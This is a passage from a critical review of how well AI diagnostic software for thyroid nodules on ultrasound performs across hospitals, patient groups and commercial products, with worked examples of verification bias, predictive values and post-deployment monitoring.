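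Another approach adapts the network to unlabelled images from the new hospital. One common method continues training until images from both hospitals produce similar values inside the network. This needs no biopsies, which is attractive for a small clinic, but it can cause errors if the share of nodules that are malignant differs between the hospitals. Malignant nodules are much more common in TN5000 than in TN3K, so a network might match the two collections by giving some benign TN3K nodules values typical of malignant ones. Zhao and colleagues write that learning from a mixture of labelled and unlabelled images improves adaptability across devices, but the example they describe uses pathology slides.

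Labels make adaptation more dependable, but they take work to produce. Sherif and colleagues' network reached an AUC of 0.914 on TN5000 after they retrained it on that collection's 3,500 training images. They give no score from before the retraining, so the gain is unknown. A network that other researchers trained fully on TN5000 reached 0.906, so a hospital with that many labelled images might do about as well by training its own.

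Federated training lets hospitals train a neural network together without sharing images. Each hospital trains a copy on its own patients and sends only the weights to a central computer, which averages them, usually giving more influence to hospitals with more images. The hospitals then continue training from the average and repeat the process. This avoids the legal and practical problems of sharing images, but it is unlikely to work better than training on the same images in one place. The results from nationwide training data are therefore a reasonable guide to what federated training could achieve. Those results were much better for regions that had supplied images than for regions that had not.

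The value of pretraining on a large collection is still unclear, because EchoCare's thyroid test did not measure how much performance drops at an unfamiliar hospital. Sabouri and colleagues measured this drop for MedSAM. The version that best outlined nodules in DDTI, which included an adapter, had an AUC of 0.851 on ThyroidXL and 0.478 on DDTI. However, MedSAM is an outlining model, so a network pretrained to recognise disease in ultrasound images might do better.

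## Whether the patients in the tests resemble the patients in clinics

An external test can include new scanners and new operators and still give a misleading score, because its patients differ from the people who come to a clinic with a lump. Studies usually include a nodule only if a doctor biopsied it with a needle or a surgeon removed it, and most nodules need neither.

### Nodules that doctors only watched

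Of the 28 studies that Zhan and colleagues pooled, 11 included only patients who had surgery, and in 14 at least half of the nodules were malignant. Only three studies had a test group in which fewer than 20% of nodules were malignant, and none came near the Stuttgart outpatient centre, where 1.1% of patients had confirmed cancer. Gatta and colleagues report that most of their 27 studies did not state whether a stable follow-up scan could count as proof that a low-risk nodule was benign. Nodules monitored with repeat scans are therefore probably scarce in those studies too.

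Leaving out nodules that were not biopsied distorts the measured accuracy, an effect known as verification bias. In an invented example, a clinic sees 1,000 nodules, 100 of them malignant. Radiologists biopsy the 260 that look suspicious and monitor the other 740.

| | Cancers the network catches | Benign nodules it clears |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicious, biopsied | 76 of 80 (95%) | 108 of 180 (60%) |
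| Harmless-looking, watched | 9 of 20 (45%) | 684 of 720 (95%) |
| All nodules | 85 of 100 (85%) | 792 of 900 (88%) |

A study of only the biopsied nodules would report a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 60%, but the figures for the whole clinic are 85% and 88%. The study overestimates sensitivity because it leaves out 11 cancers that the network missed, and underestimates specificity because it also leaves out hundreds of easy benign nodules. *Performance of ACR TI-RADS and the Bethesda System*, a study from a children's hospital, warns of the same overestimate of sensitivity when only surgery can confirm a diagnosis.

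Researchers could correct for this by confirming the diagnosis in a random tenth of the watched nodules and counting each of those ten times. In the example, this would add 74 nodules, of which only about two would be cancers. Each of these cancers that the network missed would lower the estimated sensitivity by about 10 percentage points, so the correction would be very imprecise.

Who has surgery also varies between hospitals. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* (2026), it depends on symptoms, patients' preferences and local practice as well as on scans and biopsies. Two hospitals with identical patients could therefore produce quite different test sets. The review recommends that researchers report how many consecutive nodules were eligible, how they confirmed each diagnosis and which categories they excluded. Reporting these details would take very little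 effort and would let a hospital judge whether the patients in a study resemble its own.

### Unclear biopsies and wrong ones

Leaving out nodules with indeterminate cytology, as Gatta and colleagues did, can make a network look much better than it is. Suppose 200 of 1,000 biopsied nodules are indeterminate, 50 of them malignant, and the network does no better than a coin toss on those 200. If it has a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 83% on the other 800, 80 of them malignant, then its sensitivity across all 1,000 is 73% and its specificity 77%. The coin-toss assumption is pessimistic but not absurd, since one network reached an AUC of 0.56 on indeterminate nodules.

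Clear biopsy results can also be wrong. In the figures that Cochand-Priollet and Maleki list, 4% of nodules with benign cytology are cancers and 3% of those with malignant cytology are not. If cytology labels 900 nodules benign and 100 malignant, about 36 cancers are among the 900. The effect depends on whether the network makes the same mistakes as cytology:

- If the network catches 87% of all cancers, including 87% of these 36, all of its correct warnings about the 36 count as false alarms. Its specificity appears to be about 80% when it is really 83%.
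- If it clears all 36, as it might if they are follicular cancers that look harmless on ultrasound, each one counts as a correct benign call. Its sensitivity appears to be 85%, but it really catches only 63% of the cancers.

The second case is extreme, and the 4% is probably too high, because surgeons mostly remove nodules with benign cytology when something else looks worrying. Still, errors shared by the network and the biopsy are the main concern, because the study cannot detect them.

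Wu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Revolutionizing thyroid nodule diagnosis in Hashimoto’s thyroiditis*, checked biopsy errors directly by comparing FNA results with surgery in 120 nodules. Their tables count benign as the positive result, so the sensitivity they report is what is usually called specificity. On that reading, FNA combined with a genetic test missed 4 of 101 cancers and called 3 of 19 benign nodules malignant.

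Gatta and colleagues conclude that the choice of reference standard made little difference. Pooled sensitivity was 91% in studies that used cytology and 86% in those that used histology, and specificity was 87% and 82%, respectively. Neither difference was significant, but the cytology group had only six studies, and the two groups together contain two more studies than the main estimate. Zhan and colleagues found the opposite pattern for specificity, which was 86% in the surgical studies and 83% in the rest. These results are too inconsistent to show that the choice of reference standard doesn't affect measured accuracy.

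### The same accuracy at different malignancy rates

Even if a network's sensitivity and specificity stayed exactly the same, a positive result would mean something different at each clinic. The calculation uses odds, the probability of cancer divided by the probability of no cancer:

odds after a positive result = odds before × sensitivity / (1 − specificity)

At the pooled external sensitivity of 87% and specificity of 83%, a positive result multiplies the odds of cancer by 5.1 (0.87 / 0.17), and a negative result multiplies them by 0.16 (0.13 / 0.83). The table applies these figures to 1,000 nodules.

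| Share malignant | Cancers found | Cancers missed | Benign nodules flagged | PPV | NPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, as in many studies | 435 | 65 | 85 | 84% | 86% |
| 10%, as in a specialist centre | 87 | 13 | 153 | 36% | 98% |
| 1.1%, as in Stuttgart | 10 | 1 | 168 | 5% | 99.8% |

In a clinic where half the nodules are malignant, five in six positive results are correct, but where only 10% are malignant, nearly two in three are false alarms. The negative predictive value (NPV), the share of negative results that are correct, is higher in the clinic with fewer malignant nodules. It is easy to overrate, because a doctor who called every nodule there benign would be right 90% of the time.

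The network's result matters only if it would change a decision. In the second clinic, a positive result raises the risk from 10% to 36% and a negative one lowers it to 1.7%, so a doctor who biopsies at a 10% risk and waits at 3% would decide whether to biopsy based on the result. In the third clinic, even a positive result leaves the risk at 5%, and the same doctor would not biopsy on that alone.

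Zhan and colleagues based their claim of "high clinical predictive value" on a 30% risk of cancer before the test, which a positive result raised to 71%. If the risk before the test were 10%, a positive result from the same networks would raise it to about 38%. *Integration of AI-driven ultrasound and molecular testing to improve diagnosis* similarly warns that the high share of cancers in studies limited to surgical patients raises the PPV and lowers the NPV.

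### Why sensitivity and specificity shift too

Sensitivity and specificity depend on how difficult the cases are, although textbooks often treat them as fixed properties of a test. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* shows this with a simulated disease that a doctor diagnoses when a measurement such as blood sugar passes a cut-off. In a low-risk population, most people with the disease are only just above the cut-off, so an imperfect test often misses them. Most healthy people are far below it and easy to rule out. Changing the population alone moved sensitivity and specificity by up to 30%.

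Zhan and colleagues found a specificity of 88% in thyroid studies with at least 50% malignant nodules and 79% in the rest, while sensitivity was about the same (90% and 88%). On the model above, specificity should instead be lower where more patients have the disease.

Part of the gap comes from the very low specificities at Duke and in Valladolid, both in the second group. Without these two studies, that group's specificity is about 82%, using a simple average on the log-odds scale. The remaining six-point gap may reflect which benign nodules reach a surgeon. A large, plainly benign nodule that presses on the windpipe may be removed because of the symptoms, and a network should easily classify it as benign. The groups also contain different networks, and the better ones may have been tested on sets of patients with more cancers.

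Whatever the cause of the difference, a hospital where few nodules are cancerous should plan with the lower specificity. Among 900 benign nodules, a specificity of 88% means 108 false alarms, while 79% means 189.

### Follicular cancer

A network can miss every case of a rare cancer and still have high overall sensitivity. If 5 of 100 cancers are follicular and the network misses all 5, its sensitivity falls by only 5 percentage points. Gatta and colleagues note that most of their studies concentrated on classical papillary cancer.

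Chan, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Enhanced Ultrasonographic Image Diagnosis*, deliberately included the rarer types. They trained three networks on images from 812 surgical patients at a hospital in Taiwan and kept all of each patient's images in either the training set or the test set. The table gives the results of the best network for each type and the better of two endocrinologists with over 20 years' experience. The image counts are reconstructed from the percentages.

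| Cancer type | Test images | Best network | Better endocrinologist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papillary | 97 | 81% | 59% |
| Follicular variant of papillary | 59 | 75% | 20% |
| Follicular | 33 | 73% | 30% |
| Hürthle cell | 15 | 67% | 13% |

The order matches what pathologists would expect, because follicular and Hürthle cell cancers can look just like benign tumours. But with 33 and 15 images, the differences between types could easily be due to chance. Choosing the best network separately for each type also makes the results look better than they would in a hospital, which would have to pick one network for all types. The endocrinologists saw only low-resolution crops, which probably explains some of their very poor scores.

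The networks may also have detected some cancers from differences between images that had nothing to do with the nodules. Chan and colleagues collected cancers from 2008 to 2020 but benign nodules only from 2016 to 2020, so every image from before 2016 showed a cancer. The mix of scanner makes also differed between the groups. A network that recognised older images would have detected some cancers of every type without learning what they look like. Testing only on images from 2016 onwards would have been an easy way to check for this.

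The published totals contain at least one error. One network's sensitivity and specificity are both listed as 83.7%, but its accuracy is listed as 76.5%, which is impossible. The results support reporting accuracy by cancer type, but they are weak evidence that networks can detect follicular cancer.

### Nodules under 10 mm

Rho, Chun and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnosis of thyroid micronodules on ultrasound using a deep convolutional neural network*, took a network trained on 13,560 images of nodules of at least 10 mm from Severance Hospital in Seoul and tested it on smaller nodules from the same hospital. Its AUC was 0.66. Koh and colleagues' networks, trained on the same number of images from that hospital, had reached about 0.90 to 0.94 there on larger nodules. This drop of roughly 0.25 is larger than any drop between hospitals in the paired thyroid results.

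Radiologists also found the small nodules hard to classify, with an AUC of only 0.57. The sample was unusual too, because Rho and colleagues started with 698 biopsied nodules under 10 mm and kept only the 370 with a confirmed diagnosis. Of these, 323 (87%) were malignant. As written, their rules included an indeterminate nodule if surgery proved it malignant but not if surgery proved it benign. Radiologists had already put 35 of the 47 benign nodules in the highest risk category, so the study contained few small nodules that looked harmless.

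At its chosen threshold, the network correctly classified 290 of the 323 cancers but only 18 of the 47 benign nodules. Of the 51 nodules it called benign, only those 18 were benign, an NPV of 35%. The NPV was this low mostly because 87% of the nodules tested were malignant. With the same sensitivity and specificity and 10% malignant nodules, the NPV would be 97%, but the PPV would drop from 91% to 14%, so false alarms would be the main problem.

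For nodules of 5 mm or less, Rho and colleagues raised the threshold from 56% to 90%. Specificity rose to 68%, but the network then missed 73 of 169 cancers. They chose both thresholds using the same nodules they tested the network on, so even these figures are probably optimistic.

Small nodules look much easier to diagnose in *Using Deep Neural Network to Diagnose Thyroid Nodules on Ultrasound* (Hou, Chen and colleagues, 2021). The network, from Ruijin Hospital in Shanghai, had an AUC of about 0.9 on nodules under 5 mm. It was trained on nodules of all sizes, which should help. But Hou and colleagues also counted nodules that looked low-risk as benign without a biopsy. This added monitored nodules to the test, although it made the labels less certain. Most of these nodules were probably easy to identify as benign, so accuracy on small nodules in a clinic is likely to lie between the two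 results.

The same network did worst on the largest nodules, missing about 28% of cancers over 20 mm. Missing these may matter more than missing small cancers, since Rho and colleagues describe deaths from papillary cancers under 10 mm as close to zero.

### Hashimoto's thyroiditis

Hashimoto's thyroiditis is a common autoimmune disease in which inflammation makes the gland look patchy on ultrasound. It can create areas that resemble nodules and give benign nodules the irregular margins of a cancer. Hou and colleagues compared patients with and without the disease in an internal test of their network:

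| | With Hashimoto's | Without |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.924 | 0.906 |
| Sensitivity | 88% | 87% |
| Specificity | 85% | 82% |
| PPV | 54% | 78% |

The network separated benign from malignant nodules equally well in both groups, but its positive results were much less likely to be correct in patients with Hashimoto's. The figures imply that about 17% of the images from that group showed a cancer, compared with 43% in the other group. This difference in malignancy rate alone explains the lower positive predictive value.

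Yesil (November 2026) reported in *AI Diagnostics Face Challenges in Hashimoto Nodule Screening* that the accuracy of a new system for patients with Hashimoto's thyroiditis "drops sharply" at new hospitals. The report was based on *Machine learning diagnostic model integrating ultrasound features and immune-inflammatory biomarkers* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026). The system is a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Its six inputs are two blood measurements, the nodule's stiffness, blood flow and TI-RADS category, and whether the gland contains false nodules; it does not receive images.

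The system's AUC was 0.872 on 360 patients from the training hospital in Wuxi and 0.823 on 550 patients from a hospital in Nanjing. The drop of 0.049 is about average for thyroid networks, and the published confidence intervals overlap. The AUC of TI-RADS alone also fell, from 0.742 to 0.716, so harder cases may explain about half of the drop. In Nanjing the system correctly identified 155 of 201 cancers (77%) and 262 of 349 benign nodules (75%), compared with 80% and 82% in Wuxi. Yesil attributes the drop to differences in laboratories and equipment, but Hu and colleagues did not test either explanation. "Sharply" is too strong a word for this drop, and the result is weak evidence about deep learning.

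Performance dropped much more in the study by Wu and colleagues, which did use deep learning. They trained eleven networks on patients with Hashimoto's at two hospitals, then tested them on 1,198 patients from other hospitals. Ten networks had AUCs of 0.63 to 0.87 in validation but only 0.51 to 0.64 at the other hospitals, an average drop of about 0.22. The eleventh, ResNet152, fell only from 0.886 to 0.815. Wu and colleagues emphasise the result of combining it with hand-designed measurements of the image, which gave 0.913 in validation and 0.827 at the other hospitals. It is odd that ResNet152 lost so little when closely related networks with the same basic design fell nearly to chance, so somebody should repeat the test before a hospital relies on the result.

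The choice of patients may have contributed to the failures. Every patient had surgery, and in the outside group the benign nodules looked much like the cancers. Tiny calcium specks appeared in 44% of the benign nodules and 40% of the malignant ones, and irregular margins in 70% and 63%. This can happen when surgeons remove benign nodules because they look malignant. Selection for surgery does not fully explain the failures, because the validation patients had also had surgery, although only 19 of their nodules were benign.

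About 84% of Wu and colleagues' outside patients had cancer, whereas El Aghoury and colleagues (2025) report a malignancy rate of about 2% in Hashimoto's thyroiditis. In the outside patients, the combined system detected 96% of cancers and correctly identified 81% of benign nodules. Its positive predictive value (PPV), the share of nodules classified as malignant that were cancer, was therefore 96%. At a malignancy rate of 2%, the same accuracy would give a PPV of 9%.

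### Age and sex

Zhan and colleagues report a sensitivity of 89% both in patients aged 50 or over and in younger patients. Specificity was 85% in the older group and 83% in the younger, a difference that they acknowledge was not significant, so these figures hardly support their statement that networks performed best in the older group. They also report slightly better results in studies with at least 70% women (sensitivity 90%, specificity 85%) than in studies with a lower proportion (87% and 82%).

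Both comparisons use the average age or the share of women in each study, not results for individual patients. A study with many women could report high accuracy because it had a better network or clearer images, even if that network was no more accurate in women than in men. To show whether a network works equally well across groups, researchers need to report its results separately for each group. Gatta and colleagues describe a transformer whose AUC stayed at about 0.94 across sexes, hospitals and scanners, which is encouraging. But men are often a small minority of the patients tested, and they made up about one in ten in Wu and colleagues' outside group.

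The clearest evidence that a patient's age can affect accuracy is still Yang and colleagues' study of patients aged 21 or under. The specificity of a network trained on adults fell in these patients, but the radiologists' specificity did not.

### Populations outside East Asia

Only 3 of the 28 studies that Zhan and colleagues pooled came from Western countries. Their average specificity was 74%, compared with 85% in the Asian studies, but the confidence interval ran from 39% to 93%. The interval is wide because specificity was 52% in the Duke study, 55% in the Valladolid study and 95% in a test of the second version of AIBx on patients from an American private practice.

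These three studies also had the lowest shares of malignant nodules of the 28, between 10% and 13%, and the next lowest was 21%. It is therefore unclear from this comparison whether the networks did worse because the patients were Western or because fewer of them had cancer. The second explanation is at least as plausible, since specificity was also lower in the Asian studies with fewer cancers.

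Gatta and colleagues mention genes, diet and iodine intake as reasons why results from Asia might not apply elsewhere. Iodine could matter because follicular cancer makes up a larger share of thyroid cancers where diets contain little iodine. A network that detects papillary cancers better than follicular ones could then have a lower sensitivity, even if it detected each type as well as before.

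## What tests in working clinics and of products on sale show

Most of the accuracy figures so far come from stored images, and often the people who built the network also chose the cases. A prospective study enrols patients first and runs the network before anyone knows the diagnosis, which leaves less room for favourable selection. An independent study is run by people who did not develop the network. Few thyroid products have been tested in a study that was both prospective and independent, and the results are mixed.

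### Samsung's S-Detect

Samsung builds its S-Detect software into its ultrasound scanners. The operator freezes an image and marks the nodule, and the software describes the nodule's features and classifies it as possibly benign or possibly malignant. Park, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Diagnosis of Thyroid Nodules*, compared a new deep-learning version with an older version and with ten radiologists at Severance Hospital in Seoul. They enrolled the patients in 2016 and 2017. The counts below were calculated from their percentages.

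| | Cancers caught (of 156) | Benign nodules cleared (of 130) |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 147 (94%) | 100 (77%) |
| Deep-learning version | 142 (91%) | 104 (80%) |
| Older version | 141 (90%) | 76 (58%) |

The new version did about as well as the radiologists, although they scanned live and it had only two still images of each nodule. But Samsung paid for the study and employed some of its authors. Severance had also supplied 1,215 of the 4,919 training nodules, so the test was still internal, though prospective. Park and colleagues left out nodules with indeterminate biopsy results.

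The network did badly on follicular cancer. Park and colleagues give the types of 12 cancers it missed (their sensitivity figure implies it missed 14). Five were follicular carcinomas, and the test included only six of these. The radiologists also missed five of the six, so a supervising doctor would have caught few of the ones the network missed.

Outside groups have had less success with S-Detect. *Application progress of artificial intelligence in managing thyroid disease* lists a prospective test on 236 patients in which it had a sensitivity of 95% but a specificity of only 56%. The review discusses this test among systems that use hand-designed features, so the result may be for the older version of S-Detect, which had about the same specificity in Seoul.

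The live-scanning trial in Copenhagen also used S-Detect. Twenty medical students and doctors each scanned the same five patients, one of whom had cancer. According to *Human-AI collaboration for ultrasound diagnosis of thyroid nodules*, the software identified that cancer, a 17 mm papillary tumour, in 15% of scans. One cancer provides little evidence about sensitivity in general, but the result shows that a second scan by a colleague may repeat the first mistake.

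The operators' experience did not explain the result, since S-Detect was right on 74% of the students' scans and 72% of the most experienced group's. In 11 cases, the operator changed a biopsy recommendation after seeing the software's answer. Judged against an expert panel, four changes corrected an error and seven introduced one. Students made seven of the 11 changes, though they had the least basis for overruling the software.

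### Koios DS

Koios DS uses two images of a nodule to grade the features in the American TI-RADS. It can also adjust the total score with an optional "AI Adapter". In the maker's own results, submitted to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and republished by Innolitics, the thyroid software by itself had an AUC of 0.80, a sensitivity of 67% and a specificity of 60%.

Two university hospitals have since tested the Koios software on stored images. Ashton, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Assessment of the Diagnostic Performance of a Commercially Available Artificial Intelligence Algorithm*, used a year of consecutive scans from Duke University, where one of them had earlier helped build a rival network. Fernández Velasco, Pérez López and colleagues, in *Clinical Evaluation of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Decision Support System for the Diagnosis*, tested the software in Valladolid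 with six experienced readers. Koios supplied it free for that study but took no part in the work. Wehmann and colleagues also list a small American test on nodules with indeterminate biopsies. The table gives sensitivity and then specificity, and a positive result means a recommendation to biopsy.

| Test | Nodules (cancers) | Koios alone | Doctors alone | Doctors with Koios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
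| Maker | – | 67%, 60% | – | – |
| Duke | 649 (32) | 69%, 63% | 81%, 43% | 81%, 53% |
| Valladolid | 148 (16) | 81%, 53% | 82%, 38% | 86%, 45% |
| Indeterminate nodules | 28 (7) | 86%, 76% | 100%, 33% | – |

The maker's reported sensitivity and specificity held up at Duke, which is a good result for a product in an outside test. The AUC was lower (0.70), possibly because Ashton and colleagues scored the final biopsy advice, which also depends on the nodule's size. The size rule may also explain part of the low sensitivity. By design, TI-RADS does not recommend biopsy for small nodules, so a cancer below the size limit counts as missed even if the software graded it as highly suspicious.

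Koios spared more benign nodules a biopsy than doctors did in all three outside tests, but caught fewer cancers in two of them. At Duke it missed about 10 of 32 cancers, while the radiologists missed 6. Adding the AI Adapter's points to the radiologist's own score worked better there, cutting biopsy recommendations by 17% with no change in sensitivity. However, the radiologists had caught only about 26 cancers, so a true loss of up to one in ten could have gone unnoticed.

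Zhan and colleagues' figures for the Valladolid study need correcting. They report that Koios caught 13 of 15 cancers and cleared 86 of 157 benign nodules, but the original paper describes 19 cancers among 172 nodules. Its results for the software alone are consistent with Koios catching 13 of 16 cancers and clearing 70 of 132 benign nodules, which leaves 24 nodules unaccounted for, three of them malignant. Koios therefore caught between 68% and 84% of the 19 cancers, depending on how many of those three it caught.

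Zhan and colleagues seem to have worked backwards from the abstract's sensitivity of 86.5% and specificity of 54.8%. Those figures describe doctors using Koios, and the 54.8% is apparently a misprint, since the six readers' specificities average 44.8%. The mistake matters little for the software's own specificity, because that was 53%, close to the misprinted figure. For S-Detect, the counts in the meta-analysis give a specificity of 94% on a group of 184 nodules, but Park and colleagues report 85% for the same group.

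The software's benefit to readers was smaller in the outside test. In the maker's study of 650 past cases, 15 readers' average AUC rose by 0.083, according to Innolitics. In Valladolid it rose by 0.041, from 0.776 to 0.817. One reader there gained 0.147 and the other five gained between 0.009 and 0.040. The correlation between readers' scores rose from 0.74 to 0.98, so they must have accepted most of the software's suggestions.

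### Koios on live patients in Jena

Wehmann and colleagues ran Koios on the scanner itself during routine examinations of 118 consecutive patients. None of the 276 nodules was cancerous, so the study could assess only how well Koios's grades matched those of two experts who later assessed the same images. Agreement on the TI-RADS level was barely better than chance, with a kappa of 0.13 without the AI Adapter and 0.04 with it.

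Most of this disagreement does not show in the totals. The experts put 27 nodules in the highest risk level and Koios put 26 there, but only 7 nodules were in both groups. The experts saw irregular margins in 19 nodules and Koios in 55. Only one nodule was in both groups, although about four would be expected by chance. Koios also called six of nine sponge-like nodules solid, which gave them two points instead of none, although sponge-like nodules are almost always benign.

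With the AI Adapter on, Koios recommended 69 biopsies, compared with the experts' 106. Every nodule was benign, so fewer biopsies were better, but software that never recommended one would have scored best on this measure. More worryingly, Koios moved 9 of the 27 nodules the experts rated most suspicious into the two lowest levels, where the American rules call for neither a biopsy nor a follow-up scan. The study cannot show whether Koios would do the same to a cancer that looked like those nine.

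Wehmann and colleagues suspect that the local patients are part of the reason. Jena lies in a region that long lacked iodine, so many people there have enlarged glands with several nodules pressed together, whereas Koios trained its software mainly on American patients. This explanation is plausible but untested, because the study had no comparison group from elsewhere. Consensus grading by two experts is also an imperfect standard.

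A second Spanish study, *Preliminary analysis of AI-based thyroid nodule evaluation in a non-subspecialist endocrinology setting* (2025), also suggests a problem with the software. It compared Koios with general endocrinologists in outpatient clinics. According to Wehmann and colleagues' summary, Koios called 80% of nodules solid, while the endocrinologists called 36% solid, and agreement on the TI-RADS score was close to chance (kappa 0.03). Koios had also overcalled solid nodules in Jena, by 82% to 62%.

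### AI-SONIC and AIBx

Zhan and colleagues list a prospective 2024 study by Zhou and colleagues of AI-SONIC, a product of the Chinese company Demetics. In patients from hospitals in Hangzhou, Yantai and Zhongshan, AI-SONIC correctly identified 213 of 225 cancers (95%) and 58 of 66 benign nodules (88%). These are among the best prospective results for any thyroid product. But 77% of the nodules were malignant, and because only 66 were benign, the true specificity could be anywhere from about 78% to 94%.

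In the larger study by Xu and colleagues, which had ties to Demetics, the company's network detected 87% of cancers and, by calculation, correctly classified about 93% of benign nodules. Sensitivity was lower and specificity higher than in the smaller study. A stricter threshold for calling a nodule malignant would produce this difference, so the two results are compatible.

AIBx, which Thomas and Haertling introduced in 2020, is a research system, not a product on sale. It looks for stored images that resemble the new nodule. In an independent test by Swan and colleagues, it missed 22% of cancers. *Application progress of artificial intelligence in managing thyroid disease* reports an AUC of 0.61 and a specificity of 44% for that test, so the system also raised false alarms for more than half of the benign nodules. Swan and colleagues had only one image of each nodule, a transverse view,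 which may have put the system at a disadvantage.

The second version did far better in the private-practice test that Zhan and colleagues include, correctly classifying 20 of 22 cancers and 95 of 100 benign nodules. The share of malignant nodules was similar in the two tests (about 20% in Swan and colleagues' group, judging from the published figures), so it cannot explain the gap. The software version, the images and the patients all differed between the tests, and any of these could explain it. Running both versions on Swan and colleagues' images would show how much of the improvement came from the software.

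### Biopsies avoided on paper

In the prospective study *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted ACR TI-RADS Assessment of Thyroid Nodules*, Kotan and Evren (2026) uploaded images of 1,009 nodules to ChatGPT Plus, a general-purpose chatbot, during biopsies at a hospital in Malatya, Turkey, and asked it for a TI-RADS level. Under the American size limits, the chatbot's grades would have sent 469 nodules to biopsy, 53% fewer than the 993 sent by the radiologists' grades. The chatbot also placed all 48 cancers confirmed by surgery in the two highest risk levels.

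The comparison favored the chatbot. Every patient was already having a biopsy, so nearly every nodule qualified for one under the radiologist's grade, and the chatbot could hardly do anything except lower the number of biopsies recommended. The study excluded nodules that radiologists had not sent for biopsy, although the chatbot might have recommended biopsies for some of them. Surgery confirmed the diagnosis in only 73 cases. Even with no misses among 48 cancers, the true miss rate could be as high as 7%.

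Kotan and Evren make clear that no patient actually avoided a biopsy. The same is true of ThyGPT, the 17% reduction at Duke, and the 58 nodules in Valladolid that the AI Adapter moved into levels that need no biopsy.

Doctors in Jena biopsied only three of the 106 nodules that qualified for a biopsy by the experts' grades, because they often use a radioactive tracer scan or repeat ultrasound instead. Software that eliminated all 106 recommendations would therefore have spared patients only three needle biopsies.

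Reading time has been studied less. Wehmann and colleagues cite a 2023 study of Koios by Barinov and colleagues, in which reading time fell by 24%. This is probably the maker's reader study, since both have the same number of cases. In Jena the software worked on every nodule without a technical failure, but nobody recorded how long it took.

None of these studies randomly assigned patients to care with or without the software, and none measured whether patients had fewer operations or fewer late diagnoses. The Copenhagen study is described as a clinical trial, but every operator scanned every patient first without the software and then with it.

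### What regulators have cleared

*Artificial Intelligence (AI) Tools for Thyroid Nodules on Ultrasound* (2022) reviewed several products on the American market. Wehmann and colleagues list four in clinical use: S-Detect, Koios DS, AmCAD-UT Detection from Taiwan and PIUR tUS Infinity from Austria. They report that the FDA has cleared all four and that all except AmCAD-UT have the CE mark needed for sale in the European Union.

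Most such products reach the American market through a procedure called 510(k), in which the maker shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. This requires much less evidence than showing that patients do better. In September 2024 the FDA (2024) cleared SMART-T, a program from the Singapore company See-Mode that finds nodules, describes them in TI-RADS terms and drafts a report. See-Mode had to show that it was equivalent to BU-CAD, a program for breast ultrasound.

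The permitted uses are also narrow. A clinician must review and approve SMART-T's report, and nobody may base treatment on its analysis alone. The FDA cleared Koios for use alongside the ordinary examination, on nodules suspicious for cancer in patients aged 22 or over, by doctors who have completed the maker's training. The age limit is sensible, because one network trained on adults was much less specific in younger patients. In Jena the doctors ran Koios on every nodule they found, suspicious or not, so part of the disagreement there may come from nodules outside the cleared use.

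In Europe, an independent certification body must check the maker's evidence for most diagnostic software before it can carry a CE mark. The maker usually doesn't have to publish a summary of that evidence, so a hospital may learn more about a product from its American paperwork than from its European certificate. Under 2021 guidance from China's regulator, the National Medical Products Administration, software that uses a new algorithm to help doctors decide on a diagnosis belongs in the highest-risk class, while software that only processes images or takes measurements belongs in the class below.

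### How the products fit the guidelines

The American and European TI-RADS have no rule for a network score such as 0.3, which is one reason Koios and SMART-T express their results as TI-RADS features. The doctor can check each feature against the image, correct it if needed and apply the usual size limits.

The AI Adapter adjusts a nodule's score using the computer's overall impression, which is not part of the American scoring system. A doctor who accepts a two-point reduction is therefore following the maker's rule, and cannot check the reason for it because the method is secret. The AI Adapter improved the radiologists' specificity at Duke, so the adjustment may be worthwhile, but a hospital should record the grade both with and without it.

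### Monitoring after installation

A product that passes a local test can still fail later if the hospital buys a new scanner, the maker updates the software or the mix of patients changes, and each of these changes needs a different check.

Software updates are the easiest to test. The hospital keeps a fixed set of its own images with known diagnoses and runs the new version on them before adopting it. Because the images are the same, any change in the results comes from the software. Such changes can be large. On the same 286 nodules, the older version of Samsung's system raised 54 false alarms and the newer one 26, while the number of missed cancers hardly changed.

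The FDA requires a new clearance for only some design changes, though its letter for SMART-T requires the maker to review and document all of them. A maker can also agree on a plan with the FDA in advance that lets it make specified changes without applying again. The Koios version cleared in November 2024 has no such plan, according to 510k Database's *K242130 Koios DS*. Smaller updates may still arrive without a new application, so a hospital should insist on being told about each one.

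Online services are harder to control. Kotan and Evren tested ChatGPT for a year without recording which model it was running or keeping the exact wording of their requests. The model almost certainly changed in that time, so their result may be an average over several systems, and no hospital could repeat the test exactly. Wehmann and colleagues, by contrast, used one version of Koios throughout.

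Testing the software on a new scanner requires new scans, because old images can't show how the software will perform on it. One operator can scan the same patients on both the old and new machines on the same day and count the nodules whose result changes. Suppose the result changes for 10 of 60 nodules, 9 of them from benign to malignant. If the scanners were equivalent, changes in each direction would be equally likely, and a split at least this uneven would occur only about 2% of the time. The hospital would then have good reason to check the software's threshold before using the new machine.

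Between such events, the hospital can track the share of nodules that the product flags, which requires no diagnoses. If it normally flags a share *p* of *n* nodules a month, the monthly figure should nearly always fall within:

*p* ± 3 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

If a product usually flags 25% of nodules, the expected range at a clinic with 200 nodules a month is 16% to 34%, so a month at 40% would call for an investigation. At a small clinic with 50 nodules a month, the range is wider, at 7% to 43%, so only a large change would stand out.

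This check can miss serious problems, because a product can flag the usual number of nodules but the wrong ones. The matching totals in Jena hid this kind of disagreement. A hospital should therefore also track how often the product agrees with the grade the radiologist recorded before seeing its answer.

The radiologists' grades can also serve as a control, as they do in comparisons between hospitals. If the product's results shift but the radiologists' grades don't, the cause is more likely to be the software or the images than a change in the patients.

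Missed cancers are the hardest failure to detect. A clinic that sees 2,000 nodules a year would have about 22 cancers among them at the Stuttgart centre's cancer rate of 1.1%. If the product's sensitivity fell from 87% to 75%, it would miss five or six a year instead of three, and that difference could easily be due to chance. Many of the missed cancers would be found only years later. The FDA requires makers to report injuries linked to their devices, but a doctor who made the final decision may see a late diagnosis as human error and never report it as a software fault.
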